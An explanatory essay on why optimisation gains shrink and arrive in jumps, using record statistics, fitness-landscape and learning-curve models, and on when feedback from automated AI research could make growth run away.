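# Diminishing returns, sudden breakthroughs and the question of runaway technological growth

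## What the claim says and the terms it needs

An optimisation process is any process that tries variations and keeps the better ones. In natural selection, for example, organisms vary, and the variants that leave more offspring become common. Engineering, scientific research and the training of a neural network (a program that learns through very many small adjustments to its internal numbers) also fit the description. Writers on technology often claim that in such processes each further gain takes more effort than the last, and that progress comes as long flat stretches broken by sudden advances. Both claims matter for the future of technology because some optimisation processes improve their own tools. If AI systems come to do the research that produces better AI systems, the growing effort needed for each gain might hold progress back, or the improved systems might keep speeding it up.

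Suppose a home baker changes one thing each weekend, asks her family to score the bread out of 100, and keeps the change if the score rises. In the first month she corrects the salt and the oven temperature, and the score goes from 40 to 70. The next month adds 6 points and the month after that adds 2. She is seeing diminishing returns, which means that each further unit of search effort yields a smaller gain than the one before, on a stated scale of measurement. Nothing helps for the next ten weekends. This is a plateau, a stretch of continued search with little or no measured improvement. On the eleventh weekend she bakes in a lidded iron pot, which traps the steam, and the score rises 10 points. This is a breakthrough, a single improvement that is large compared with the recent trend.

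So far nothing has made the baker a faster experimenter, because a better loaf does not help her bake the next one. Feedback occurs when an improvement makes the search for the next improvement faster or better. In her case, this happens only when she changes how she searches, for instance by baking eight small test rolls at a time instead of one loaf. Bakers quickly run out of such tricks, but computing has more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), lists AI systems that found better ways to train neural networks, designed a more efficient method of multiplying matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems.

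### Shrinking gains, uneven gains and gains that feed back

Arguments about runaway growth tend to conflate three claims: that a fixed effort yields less and less, that gains arrive unevenly, and that gains raise later effort. Each can be true without the others. The baker's returns shrank for months with no feedback, and a prospector who drills at random may strike oil at very uneven intervals without the strikes getting smaller.

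Research with diminishing returns can still accelerate if its results speed up further research. Suppose computers do all the research in a laboratory, and the research makes the computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. Because returns diminish, each doubling takes more work than the one before, but the computers doing it are twice as fast. If each doubling needs three times the work of the last, the second takes three years and the third four and a half, so progress slows. If each needs twice the work, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes two years. If each needs one and a half times the work, the second takes 18 months and the third 13.5, with each interval a quarter shorter than the last. Returns diminish in all three cases, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is not enough to rule out acceleration. It must also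 be shown that the difficulty grows faster than the researchers' ability.

A system can keep improving itself without its intelligence ever passing a fixed limit. The technologist Ramez Naam, in a passage quoted by the essayist Gwern, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. He reckoned that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. By the same rule, however, the team could never have built the AI. If we assume that it did, apply the square rule from there, and give every design project the same amount of time, the successors reach about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7 times the team's level, approaching a limit of 4. Naam's conclusion that this falls short of escape velocity still holds. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) gives a simpler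 example, in which a system whose every gain is half the previous one improves itself forever but never gets past double its starting intelligence.

Uneven progress mostly affects timing. During a plateau, a feedback loop has no new gains to build on, even if progress is good on average over the long run. A laboratory that needs one missing idea may wait years for it, and the idea can then lead to a run of quick gains. An observer who sees only the plateau can't easily tell whether the process is waiting for such an idea or has reached a ceiling (a level of performance that a given method, or any method, cannot exceed).

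### Four kinds of growth

Four broad regimes cover the possible outcomes. The paths in the table are invented, and all start from a level of 1.

| Regime | Percentage growth rate | Level in years 0 to 4 | Level in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Falls | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | Stays constant | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 32 |
| Super-exponential without an asymptote | Keeps rising, yet the level is finite at every date | 1, 2, 16, 512, 65,536 | About 34 million |
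| Singular | Rises without bound as a fixed date approaches | 1, 1.25, 1.67, 2.5, 5 | Infinite |

"Slowing" refers only to the percentage rate; the slowing path here still adds the same amount every year. An asymptote is a vertical line on the chart, at a date the curve approaches while its height passes every finite value. In year 4, the slowing path and the singular path are both at 5. A technology's level is therefore weak evidence of which regime it is in, and a singular path can lag behind the others until shortly before the asymptote.

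Many authors overlook the difference between super-exponential and singular growth. Economists usually write the rate of improvement as a power of the level already reached, and in that family of equations every super-exponential path is also singular. Ord argues that this follows only from the choice of equation. Real improvements come in rounds, and a round's cycle time is the time from making an improvement to using it in the search for the next one. Growth can be singular only if cycle times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Otherwise, it may still be super-exponential.

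Runaway growth is a broader term than either. It means acceleration that sustains itself through feedback without any increase in outside inputs, whether or not the curve is singular and even if a ceiling later stops it. The condition about inputs excludes an industry that improves faster each year because its investors double the budget annually.

Taking these models seriously doesn't require believing in a literal infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field does; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality before it reaches infinity. The paths still differ under a finite ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the exponential path in the table reaches it in just under 20 years, the super-exponential path in about four and a half years, and the singular path less than three minutes before the end of year 5. The slowing path takes almost a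 million years. The British statistician I. J. Good was one of the first to write about "explosive" progress driven by machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he defined the word modestly, as progress far faster than any before in science.

The question is then how high the ceiling is, and opinions on it rest on little evidence. Good thought it "odds on" that no ceiling would keep machines below gifted humans. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to the limit, or that the limit is far above it. Ord distinguishes several limits that might apply at different levels. For example, the best possible neural network may fall well short of what some other design could do with the same computation, and a system may lack the data to learn certain skills at all. He also points out that growth can be disruptive even if the shape of the curve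 stays the same. If automation only made research run ten times as fast, each calendar year would bring a decade of progress.

### The choice of scale

Whether returns diminish depends on the units. The standard example is chess, where players and programs have Elo ratings. Ord explains that the rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. The odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. With the usual constants, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one.

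If a chess program starts level with an opponent who never improves and gains 50 Elo points a year, then, ignoring draws, its odds of winning are 10 to 1 after 8 years, 100 to 1 after 16 and 1,000 to 1 after 24. Its progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in odds. Its share of games won rises from 50% to 91%, then 99%, then 99.9%, which looks like diminishing returns. All three descriptions are accurate. Real chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and Ord observes that papers which contrast this "merely linear" record with faster progress elsewhere could as well have called it exponential.

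A chart's scale can also make growth at a steady rate look like a breakthrough. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) recalls that the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes, also in two years, and seemed to have appeared suddenly. The later growth looks like an explosion on a linear chart, but the number of nodes quadrupled in both periods, so they have the same slope on a logarithmic chart, where equal steps represent equal multiples.

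Rescaling doesn't change everything, though. A complete standstill is still a standstill in any units. Rescaling also leaves unchanged the year in which a program first beats a given champion and the number of researcher-years between two milestones. As Ord notes, a quantity that reaches infinity at a finite date also does so on a logarithmic scale, so switching between a measure and its logarithm cannot create or remove singular growth. Other changes of measure can, as when a machine stops making mistakes altogether and its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its reliability only reaches 100%.

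Intelligence has no agreed unit, so many models of AI progress instead use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A program that does the same job with half the computation is twice as efficient. This measure has a clear meaning and connects directly to feedback, since more efficient programs let the same computers do more research, but it does not measure how much cleverer that research becomes.

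### Good, Kurzweil and the complexity brake

The modern debate goes back to Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

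The argument makes a strong case for feedback but hardly addresses the size of the returns. Every machine in Walsh's halving series is better than its predecessor, as Good requires, yet the series levels off at double the starting level. Good offered only guesses about size. He thought it fairly probable that a machine able to match ordinary human intellect could become ultraintelligent at double the cost. In a note to the 1962 essay, he also considered the opposite possibility, that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would have insurmountable problems of organisation, just as a business can grow too large.

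Kurzweil generalised from history rather than arguing by deduction. According to his "law of accelerating returns", each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, supplies more capable methods for the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. He accepted that any single approach has diminishing returns. In his account, each approach follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off, after which a new approach takes over. These breakthroughs sustain the long-run trend, and he counted five such approaches in computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. His main evidence was the speed per dollar of 49 machines, which by his reckoning doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

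Despite the name "Singularity", Kurzweil wrote that growth rates "remain finite", so the table lists his model as super-exponential rather than singular. If spending is constant, the feedback between knowledge and computing power produces exponential growth, which has a constant growth rate. Growth becomes super-exponential only when he adds spending that itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil regarded that spending as a response to progress, which may well be right, but in his equations it depends only on time.

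In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves replied in an article for *MIT Technology Review*, proposing a "complexity brake". In the passage that Walsh quotes, they argue that as researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge, and their theories have to become more complicated to fit what they find. Their main example was the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) picked out their remark that its neural structure gets harder to understand as scientists learn more. Allen and Greaves thus explain diminishing returns by the subject matter getting harder as the work proceeds.

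How strongly the complexity brake applies depends on the route to machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) summarizes the argument as allowing for three routes: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. The brake applies most strongly to the first. Good had already guessed that builders could do without much of the theory, because an artificial neural network would learn by itself most of what it needed about meaning. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book whose title he parodied.

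The AI researcher François Chollet made a more general objection in *The Singularity is not coming*. He argued that science already feeds its past results into current research and employs an exponentially growing number of people, yet its progress is linear. He would expect a self-improving AI to stagnate for the same reason. Chollet and Kurzweil agree that feedback exists, but they disagree about whether it is strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty and about what to count as progress. Chollet dismissed patents because he thought they measure how many people work in a field, while Kurzweil's best series measured calculations per dollar. Calculations per dollar could grow exponentially while scientific understanding grows linearly, if each equal step in understanding takes a constant multiple of the computation that the last one took.

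## Mathematical models of search: why gains shrink and arrive in steps

Economists, biologists and physicists have built detailed models of search without feedback, in which the searcher never gets faster. These models isolate how quickly improvements become harder to find. Even without feedback, gains shrink and plateaus appear.

### Random trials and records

Suppose the home baker instead bakes a new, randomly chosen recipe every weekend and remembers only the best one so far. A loaf that beats all earlier loaves is a record. The first loaf is automatically a record, and the second beats it half the time. The third sets a record one time in three, since each of the three loaves is equally likely to be the best. Likewise, the nth loaf sets a record with probability 1/n. As *A record-driven growth process* (2008) points out, this argument uses only comparisons between trials, so the timing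 of records is the same for every continuous distribution of quality.

Adding these probabilities gives the average number of records in n trials, which *Extremes and Records* (2019) puts at about ln n + 0.577, where ln is the natural logarithm. On average, the first thousand trials produce about 7.5 records and the next 999,000 add about 6.9, for a total of about 14.4 in a million trials.

The same rule makes plateaus longer. If a record falls on trial 100, there is an even chance that the next one comes after trial 200 and a one-in-ten chance that it comes after trial 1,000. The average wait is infinite, because very long waits are not rare enough to keep it finite. It is easier to look back, because the latest record is equally likely to have fallen on any trial so far. At any moment, then, there is an even chance that the current plateau has lasted for more than half of the search. A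 field with 40 years of steady effort and no advance in the last 20 could be doing as well as chance allows. *Records in a changing world* describes records as predictable "only with hindsight".

### How the tail sets the size of gains

The size of the gains depends on the distribution, particularly its upper tail, meaning how quickly outcomes become rarer as they get better. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) proves that, whatever the distribution, after a large number of trials K the chance that the next trial beats the best so far is about 1/K. The exact chance depends on how lucky the earlier trials were. The best result after K trials is therefore roughly the level that one trial in K would exceed. The table gives that level for four distributions.

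| Distribution of quality | 1,000 trials | 1 million trials | 1 billion trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Pareto with tail exponent 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a level x falls as x^(−a), where a is the tail exponent. The best of n trials then grows as n^(1/a), so with an exponent of 2, a hundred times as many trials give a best result ten times as good. With a normal distribution, going from a thousand trials to a billion less than doubles the best result's lead over the average. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scale, because the logarithm of a Pareto quantity follows an exponential distribution. For example, a search that looks explosive when measured by the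 odds of winning at chess would look modest in Elo points, which are a logarithmic measure of those odds.

A searcher breaks records equally often when drawing from the uniform distribution, which has a ceiling at 1, and from the Pareto distribution, which has none. We therefore cannot tell from the timing of breakthroughs whether a ceiling exists.

In the Pareto case with tail exponent a, each doubling of total trials brings 1/a doublings of quality. This ratio is called the returns to research (r), the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If a is 2, r is 0.5.

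### Steady growth from rising effort

Samuel Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used a model of this kind to explain a puzzle in American data. Research employment had grown sixfold in four decades, while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. (These figures also count against Chollet's view that patents merely measure how many people work in a field.)

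In Kortum's account, every research idea is a random draw that sets the quality of some product, and an inventor gets a patent only if the idea beats all earlier ones for that product, so each patent marks a new record. A product with 1,000 ideas behind it will yield about 0.69 patents on average from the next 1,000 ideas, the same number from the 2,000 after that, and the same again from the following 4,000. If research effort doubles at regular intervals, patents therefore arrive at a constant rate. This part of the argument holds for any distribution of idea quality.

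A constant flow of patents produces a constant percentage growth rate in productivity only if the average patent brings the same percentage improvement however good the product already is. Kortum proved in an earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), that only a Pareto distribution has this property. With a tail exponent of 10, for instance, an idea that beats the current best is on average 11% better, whether the current best scores 2 or 2,000.

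Productivity growth then equals r times the growth rate of the research stock, which is all the research done to date. If the number of researchers stopped growing, they would still find improvements, but productivity growth would fall towards zero. In Kortum's model, firms keep hiring researchers because patents, though harder to get, are worth more as the economy grows.

With realistic numbers, research contributes little to productivity growth. Kortum reported that econometric estimates of r were generally below 0.1. A sixfold rise in four decades is about 4.5% a year, so an r of 0.1 would add less than half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Kortum calculated that, with such estimates, industrial research accounts for only 10–20% of the growth observed.

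The 1994 version leaves out knowledge spillovers, in which one discovery improves the ideas open to later researchers. Kortum omitted them for simplicity, not because he thought them unimportant. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* treats the patent record as a limit on how strong spillovers could have been, because very strong ones would have prevented the fall in patents per researcher. This is some evidence against strong feedback of this type in the twentieth century, but it assumes that inventors kept patenting the same share of their inventions, which Kortum thought needed more research.

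Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev had already modelled one such spillover in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976). In their model, applied researchers search a given distribution and basic research shifts it. They found that if both efforts stay constant, technology eventually advances at the pace of basic knowledge, and the amount of applied research determines only how far practice lags behind. Adding engineers would then speed up progress temporarily, before it returned to the old rate.

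Jones was uneasy about having to assume that ideas follow a Pareto distribution to get growth. His alternative treats ideas as recipes. Each recipe can include or leave out any of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. The economist George Akerlof is said to have objected that most such combinations are like chicken ice cream, but the best recipe still improves as ingredients are added. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, going from 20 ingredients (about a million recipes) to 30 (about a billion) raises the quality of the best recipe from 13.8 to 20.7, in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best recipe.

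This replaces one strong assumption with another. The number of recipes that researchers have assessed must double with every new ingredient, so it has to grow far faster than the number of researchers. But Jones offers a test, which is that Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of valuable ideas while his own predicts a rising one. As evidence, Jones cites rising counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications. Part of the disagreement is over what to count, since Kortum's flat series covered only inventions for which the inventor sought protection first in the United States. Kortum acknowledged that a count of all US patents would have shown a clear rise.

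### Searching from the current design

Real designers usually change the design they have rather than start afresh with each trial, and so does natural selection. Biologists picture this as a walk on a fitness landscape, where each point is a possible design, its neighbours are the designs one small change away, and its height is how well it performs. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) begins with the most rugged case, in which the heights of neighbouring designs are unrelated.

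Their example was a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) with 100 links. Each link can be any of 20 amino acids, so every peptide has 1,900 neighbours. The walker tries neighbours at random and moves to the first one that is better. On average, this neighbour ranks halfway between the current design and the best possible one, so each step halves the share of neighbours that are better still and doubles the expected wait for the next step. From the worst possible start, the number of better neighbours falls from 1,900 to about 950, then 475, and reaches zero after about 11 steps. Kauffman and Levin call this an upper bound because their calculation ignores lucky steps that go most of the way to the best design.

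The walker has then reached a local peak, a design better than all its neighbours. This method of search can go no further, though much better designs may exist elsewhere. Rugged landscapes have enormous numbers of such peaks, and a walker can reach only a tiny fraction of them from any given start. A greedy walker, who checks every neighbour and moves to the best one, does worse and gets stuck after fewer than two steps on average.

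Kauffman and Levin compared their bound with the way the immune system refines its antibodies. The relevant stretch of DNA has about 1,000 neighbours, which implies at most about 10 improvements. The data they cited typically showed six to eight, though some researchers had counted up to 30 mutations. They warned against reading too much into the match, because hardly anyone had observed the intermediate steps.

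Most landscapes are smoother than this, because similar designs tend to perform similarly. A walker can escape a local peak by making a long jump, changing many features at once. Kauffman and Levin compare this to moving through the Alps, where the altitude a metre away is almost the same but 50 kilometres away it could be anything. A long jump is therefore close to a fresh random trial, and the expected wait for the next improvement roughly doubles after each success.

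They tested this on a 100-city travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through all the cities. Their rule predicts one improvement each time the rounds of trials double, and the simulations gave about 0.8. The theory of records implies 0.69, so the true figure is probably below one.

Medium-length jumps worked best. Swapping one pair of cities at a time brought quick progress that soon stopped. Making two or three swaps at once kept finding improvements for much longer, but four did worse than three because such a large change threw away too much of what was already good. Kauffman and Levin concluded that an efficient search should range widely at first and then stay close to what works. They expected technology to follow the same pattern. Soon after the first crude bicycle, designers could easily think of many radically different improvements, but later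 designers struggled to find even small ones. After the local gains run out, progress resumes only when a long jump lands on the slope of a better hill, where a new run of small improvements begins.

Complexity also limits random search, because the more parts it has to get right, the closer its results stay to the average. In simulated networks of genes, where an unselected network scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1, 100 generations of long jumps brought networks of 20 genes to 0.88, networks of 50 genes to 0.77 and networks of 100 genes to 0.67.

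*Optimal search on a technology landscape* (Kauffman, Lobo and Macready, 2000) brought these ideas into economics by defining a distance between technologies, so that a model could distinguish small modifications from radical changes. Economists had usually treated a firm's search as random sampling from a fixed distribution, which ignores how what a firm tries next depends on its present technology. The model gives every possible technology a reservation price, which is the value of the firm's current technology at which the firm would be indifferent about trying the new one. A firm can therefore be right to stop searching before it reaches a peak if no trial is worth its cost, and from outside this would look like a plateau.

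### Learning curves and interdependent parts

Manufacturers have long known that the unit cost of a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. This pattern is called the learning curve. The drop is typically 20%, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, derived the pattern from random search in a fixed set of possibilities. His theory also fits three departures from the smooth curve: a slow start, irregular improvements and an eventual end to cost reduction.

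The simplest version has one component, and each trial proposes a random cost, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After t trials, the lowest cost found averages 1/(1 + t), so doubling the trials roughly halves the cost. A trial succeeds if it beats the lowest cost so far, and each success halves that cost on average. But the chance of success on any trial equals the current cost, so that chance halves too, and the next success takes twice as long. Because each success brings the same average percentage gain while the wait rises in inverse proportion to the cost, cost follows a power law in the number of trials, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

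Muth's mathematics is closely related to Kortum's, because if costs can fall arbitrarily close to zero in this way, output per unit of cost has a Pareto tail. The smooth learning curve therefore depends on there being no minimum cost. If there were one, the curve would flatten as the product's cost approached it.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) extended the derivation to products with many interacting parts. In the model, changing one component also changes the costs of the components that depend on it. Each trial picks a component at random, draws new costs for it and its dependents, which form a cluster of d components, and keeps the change only if the cluster's total cost falls. In the simplest case, every cluster has the same size.

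The cost then falls as t^(−1/(γd)), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The cluster size d matters because several costs must come out low together. With γ equal to 1, halving the cost takes twice as many trials when d is 1, but eight times as many when d is 3, which gives the familiar 20% fall in cost per doubling of trials. The total number of components has no effect on the long-run exponent, though a product with more parts takes longer to reach it. If technology is measured as output per unit of cost, r is 1/(γd), and engineers could raise it by designing products whose parts depend less on one another.

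When clusters differ in size, some components become bottlenecks, which are necessary parts that improve more slowly than the rest. A component can improve as part of any cluster that contains it, so how fast it improves depends on the smallest of those clusters. The slowest component is the one whose smallest cluster is larger than that of any other component, and it eventually accounts for most of the remaining cost.

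The number of bottlenecks determines whether progress is smooth. McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven components each, running each design 50,000 times. In one, four components tied as the slowest to improve, and their lucky and unlucky periods averaged out, so total cost fell steadily. In another, a single component lagged far behind the others, and total cost fell in random steps, with long flat stretches and occasional large drops. After a large drop, the next-slowest component mattered more, so progress was faster for a while. Both designs followed the same rules of search, so the product's structure is enough to explain the large drops without assuming a flash of genius behind each one.

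McNerney and colleagues acknowledged that their model is simplified, since engineers sometimes redesign the product and change which parts depend on which, and an intelligent designer should do better than random trials. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that the models in this tradition all leave out the exchange between science and technology. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017) describes performance as improving exponentially with time, at widely varying rates. A power law in the number of trials gives exponential improvement over time only if the number of trials itself grows exponentially, a condition Kortum also needed.

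### Hidden change during a plateau

In the record model, failed trials during a plateau do nothing to prepare the next success. In other models, changes made during a plateau can make a later success possible. Suppose the lidded iron pot improves bread only if the dough is wetter than usual, and wetter dough by itself makes no difference to the score. If the baker rejects every change that fails to raise the score, she will never find the combination by changing one thing at a time. If she sometimes keeps a harmless change, she may already be using wet dough when she tries the pot, and her family would see a sudden improvement after ten weekends without any.

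In biology, a neutral change is one that has no effect on fitness. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, in *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*, analysed evolving populations in which neutral changes are common. Selection holds average fitness nearly constant while individuals drift at random among genetic variants that perform equally well. Eventually an individual reaches a "portal", a variant from which a mutation leads to higher fitness, and its descendants take over the population. This pattern of long stasis and sudden bursts is called epochal evolution. *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks* lists reports of it in fossils, evolving bacteria and computer-simulated organisms.

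Lobo, Miller and Fontana (2004), in *Neutrality in Technological Landscapes*, applied the idea to firms. Firms in market economies innovate routinely, although standard landscape models imply that firms which search locally should keep getting stuck on local peaks. Lobo and colleagues argue that many apparent peaks are parts of long, level ridges. A firm that accepts changes that leave it no worse off can wander along a ridge until it reaches a point where it can improve again, which it could not do if it required a measurable gain from every change.

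Level ridges can exist in technology only if different designs perform about equally well. Lobo and colleagues point to the late 1950s, when propeller, turboprop and jet airliners were all in commercial service. Firms also measure performance imprecisely, so small differences can go unnoticed. This evidence makes such ridges plausible, but it doesn't establish how common they are or how far they extend. If they are common, a plateau in measured performance is weak evidence that the work is wasted.

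### The unseen tail

Every conclusion about the size of future gains depends on the upper tail of the distribution of ideas, and nobody knows its shape. It is hard to infer from how the best result improves. For example, two searches whose results start at a level of 1 can have the same best result after a thousand trials, even if one has a Pareto tail (exponent 10) and the other an exponential tail.

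| Trials | Typical best, Pareto tail | Typical best, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 5.0 |

Up to a thousand trials, the two searches never differ by more than about 0.1. Luck easily hides a gap of that size, since the best of a thousand trials in the Pareto search falls between about 1.8 and 2.7 nine times out of ten. By a trillion trials, one search has done three times as well as the other. A complete list of failed trials would help to tell them apart, but any estimate of outcomes rarer than one in a thousand would still be an extrapolation. A third distribution could match either of these up to a level of 2 but have no outcomes above 2.1, and there would be little sign of that limit in the first thousand trials.

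## Mathematical models of feedback: when shrinking gains still allow runaway growth

Kortum's researchers and McNerney's engineers search no faster when their technology improves. In a model of feedback, the speed of improvement depends on the level of technology already reached, usually as a power:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant that scales that speed, and p is the growth exponent. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. If p is 1, the speed also doubles, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. If p is 0.9, the speed rises by only 87% and the percentage growth rate falls. If p is 1.1, the speed rises by 114% and the percentage growth rate climbs.

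To solve the equation, put everything involving A on one side, which gives dA/A^p = k dt, and add up both sides from the start. If A begins at 1 and p is not exactly 1, the result is

A^(1−p) = 1 + (1−p)kt

When p is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential e^(kt). When p is above 1, the left-hand side is a negative power of A, and the right-hand side shrinks steadily to zero at time 1/((p−1)k). A negative power of A can equal zero only if A is infinite, so A becomes infinite at that time. The table uses k = 0.7 per year.

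| Year | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 2.01 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 33 | 74 |
| 10 | 202 | 1,097 | 169,000 |
| 14.3 | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

The three paths are within about 5% of each other after one year. The first doubling takes about a year on each, and every later doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. When p is 1.1, each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last, so infinitely many fit into 14.3 years. When p is 0.9, each doubling is about 7% longer than the last.

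Measuring the growth rate itself doesn't help much at first. After A has risen tenfold, the percentage growth rate is 26% higher if p is 1.1 and 21% lower if p is 0.9. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord describes the available measurements of intelligence as rough and noisy, and warns that they will be of little use if the true value is near the border.

A high growth rate is also poor evidence of runaway growth, because k changes the pace but not the regime. Suppose one laboratory has p = 0.9 and k = 1.4, and another has p = 1.1 and k = 0.7. The first laboratory, whose growth is slowing, leads for seven years, until both stand at 1,024. After another seven years, it has reached about 59,000 and the second has gone to infinity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model, in which problems get harder as research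 advances and feedback arrives after a delay. In its minimal version, extra computers or money strengthen the feedback and the drag from harder problems in the same proportion. The paper recommends estimating both over successive rounds of development instead of inferring the regime from the slope of a benchmark chart.

### Jones's equation and the threshold for runaway growth

The exponent p lumps several effects together. Jones had separated them in a 1995 model of research, which can be written as

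dA/dt = cL^λA^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only 52% faster, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 29% if β is 0.5 and by 38% if β is 0.7.

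As in Kortum's model, percentage growth falls towards zero unless the workforce keeps growing. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to exponential population growth.

AI that can do research as well as people would supply researchers in a different way. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that a laboratory has a fixed stock of computers. Doubling A lets it run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L in Jones's equation makes the speed of improvement proportional to A^λ × A^(1−β), and so

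p = 1 + λ − β

Growth runs away if λ/β exceeds 1. When research labour grows at a steady rate, this ratio equals r, the returns to research.

When λ is 0.6, a β of 0.5 gives r = 1.2 and p = 1.1, which is the runaway path in the table. A β of 0.7 gives r = 0.86 and p = 0.9, which is the slowing path. Ideas get harder to find on both paths. After its efficiency doubles, the laboratory needs 78% more researchers to keep its percentage growth rate if β is 0.5, and 124% more if β is 0.7. The doubling gives it 100% more, which is more than enough in the first case but too few in the second.

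The earlier example of a laboratory whose computers do all the research follows the same rule, with no duplicated effort (λ = 1). If each doubling of speed takes three times the work of the last, r is 0.63. If it takes twice the work, r is 1, and if it takes one and a half times the work, r is 1.71.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a similar threshold when research can raise the capability of AI systems as well as their efficiency. The quantity that has to exceed 1 is a "binding" return defined over both kinds of gain, not simply λ/β. If it equals 1, the growth rate settles at a constant. If it exceeds 1, each 1% increase in cumulative research, net of duplication, raises the growth rate by a percentage equal to the excess. At a value of 1.2, 10% more research makes growth only about 2% faster, so growth accelerates slowly at first when the return is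 just above 1.

### Does better AI mean more research labour?

The threshold of r = 1 depends on the assumption that L grows in proportion to A. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound because it includes only gains in efficiency, while AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Walsh doubts that more or faster thinking achieves much by itself. Adapting an idea from the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, he says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested in reply that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game, and that nobody will know until someone runs the experiment on a simulated dog. This untested possibility doesn't show that more or faster thinking is enough, but Walsh's example matters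 less if the AI researchers already match human ones, as the efficiency model assumes.

Walsh's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people still had to improve the algorithms that trained them. In the model, research labour might therefore grow only as A^m, with m well below 1. The growth exponent is then 1 + mλ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth runs away only if m is above 0.83.

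Yampolskiy answered that a system better than people in every field would also be better at AI research, but he conceded that this objection was probably Walsh's strongest. AI systems have since found better methods for training neural networks, so m is no longer zero, but those examples don't establish that it is near 0.83.

Feedback can also run between research sectors and through the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled a network in which progress in one research sector helps the others, while rising output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined loops overcome diminishing returns, even though one loop alone might be too weak. In the slowing case of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.7, for example, p rises above 1 if the laboratory spends its earnings from better AI on computers and each doubling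 of efficiency pays for at least 13% more computing power. When Davidson and colleagues automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors in a simple simulation, it produced a singularity within six years. They calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress, so the date depends on those trends holding.

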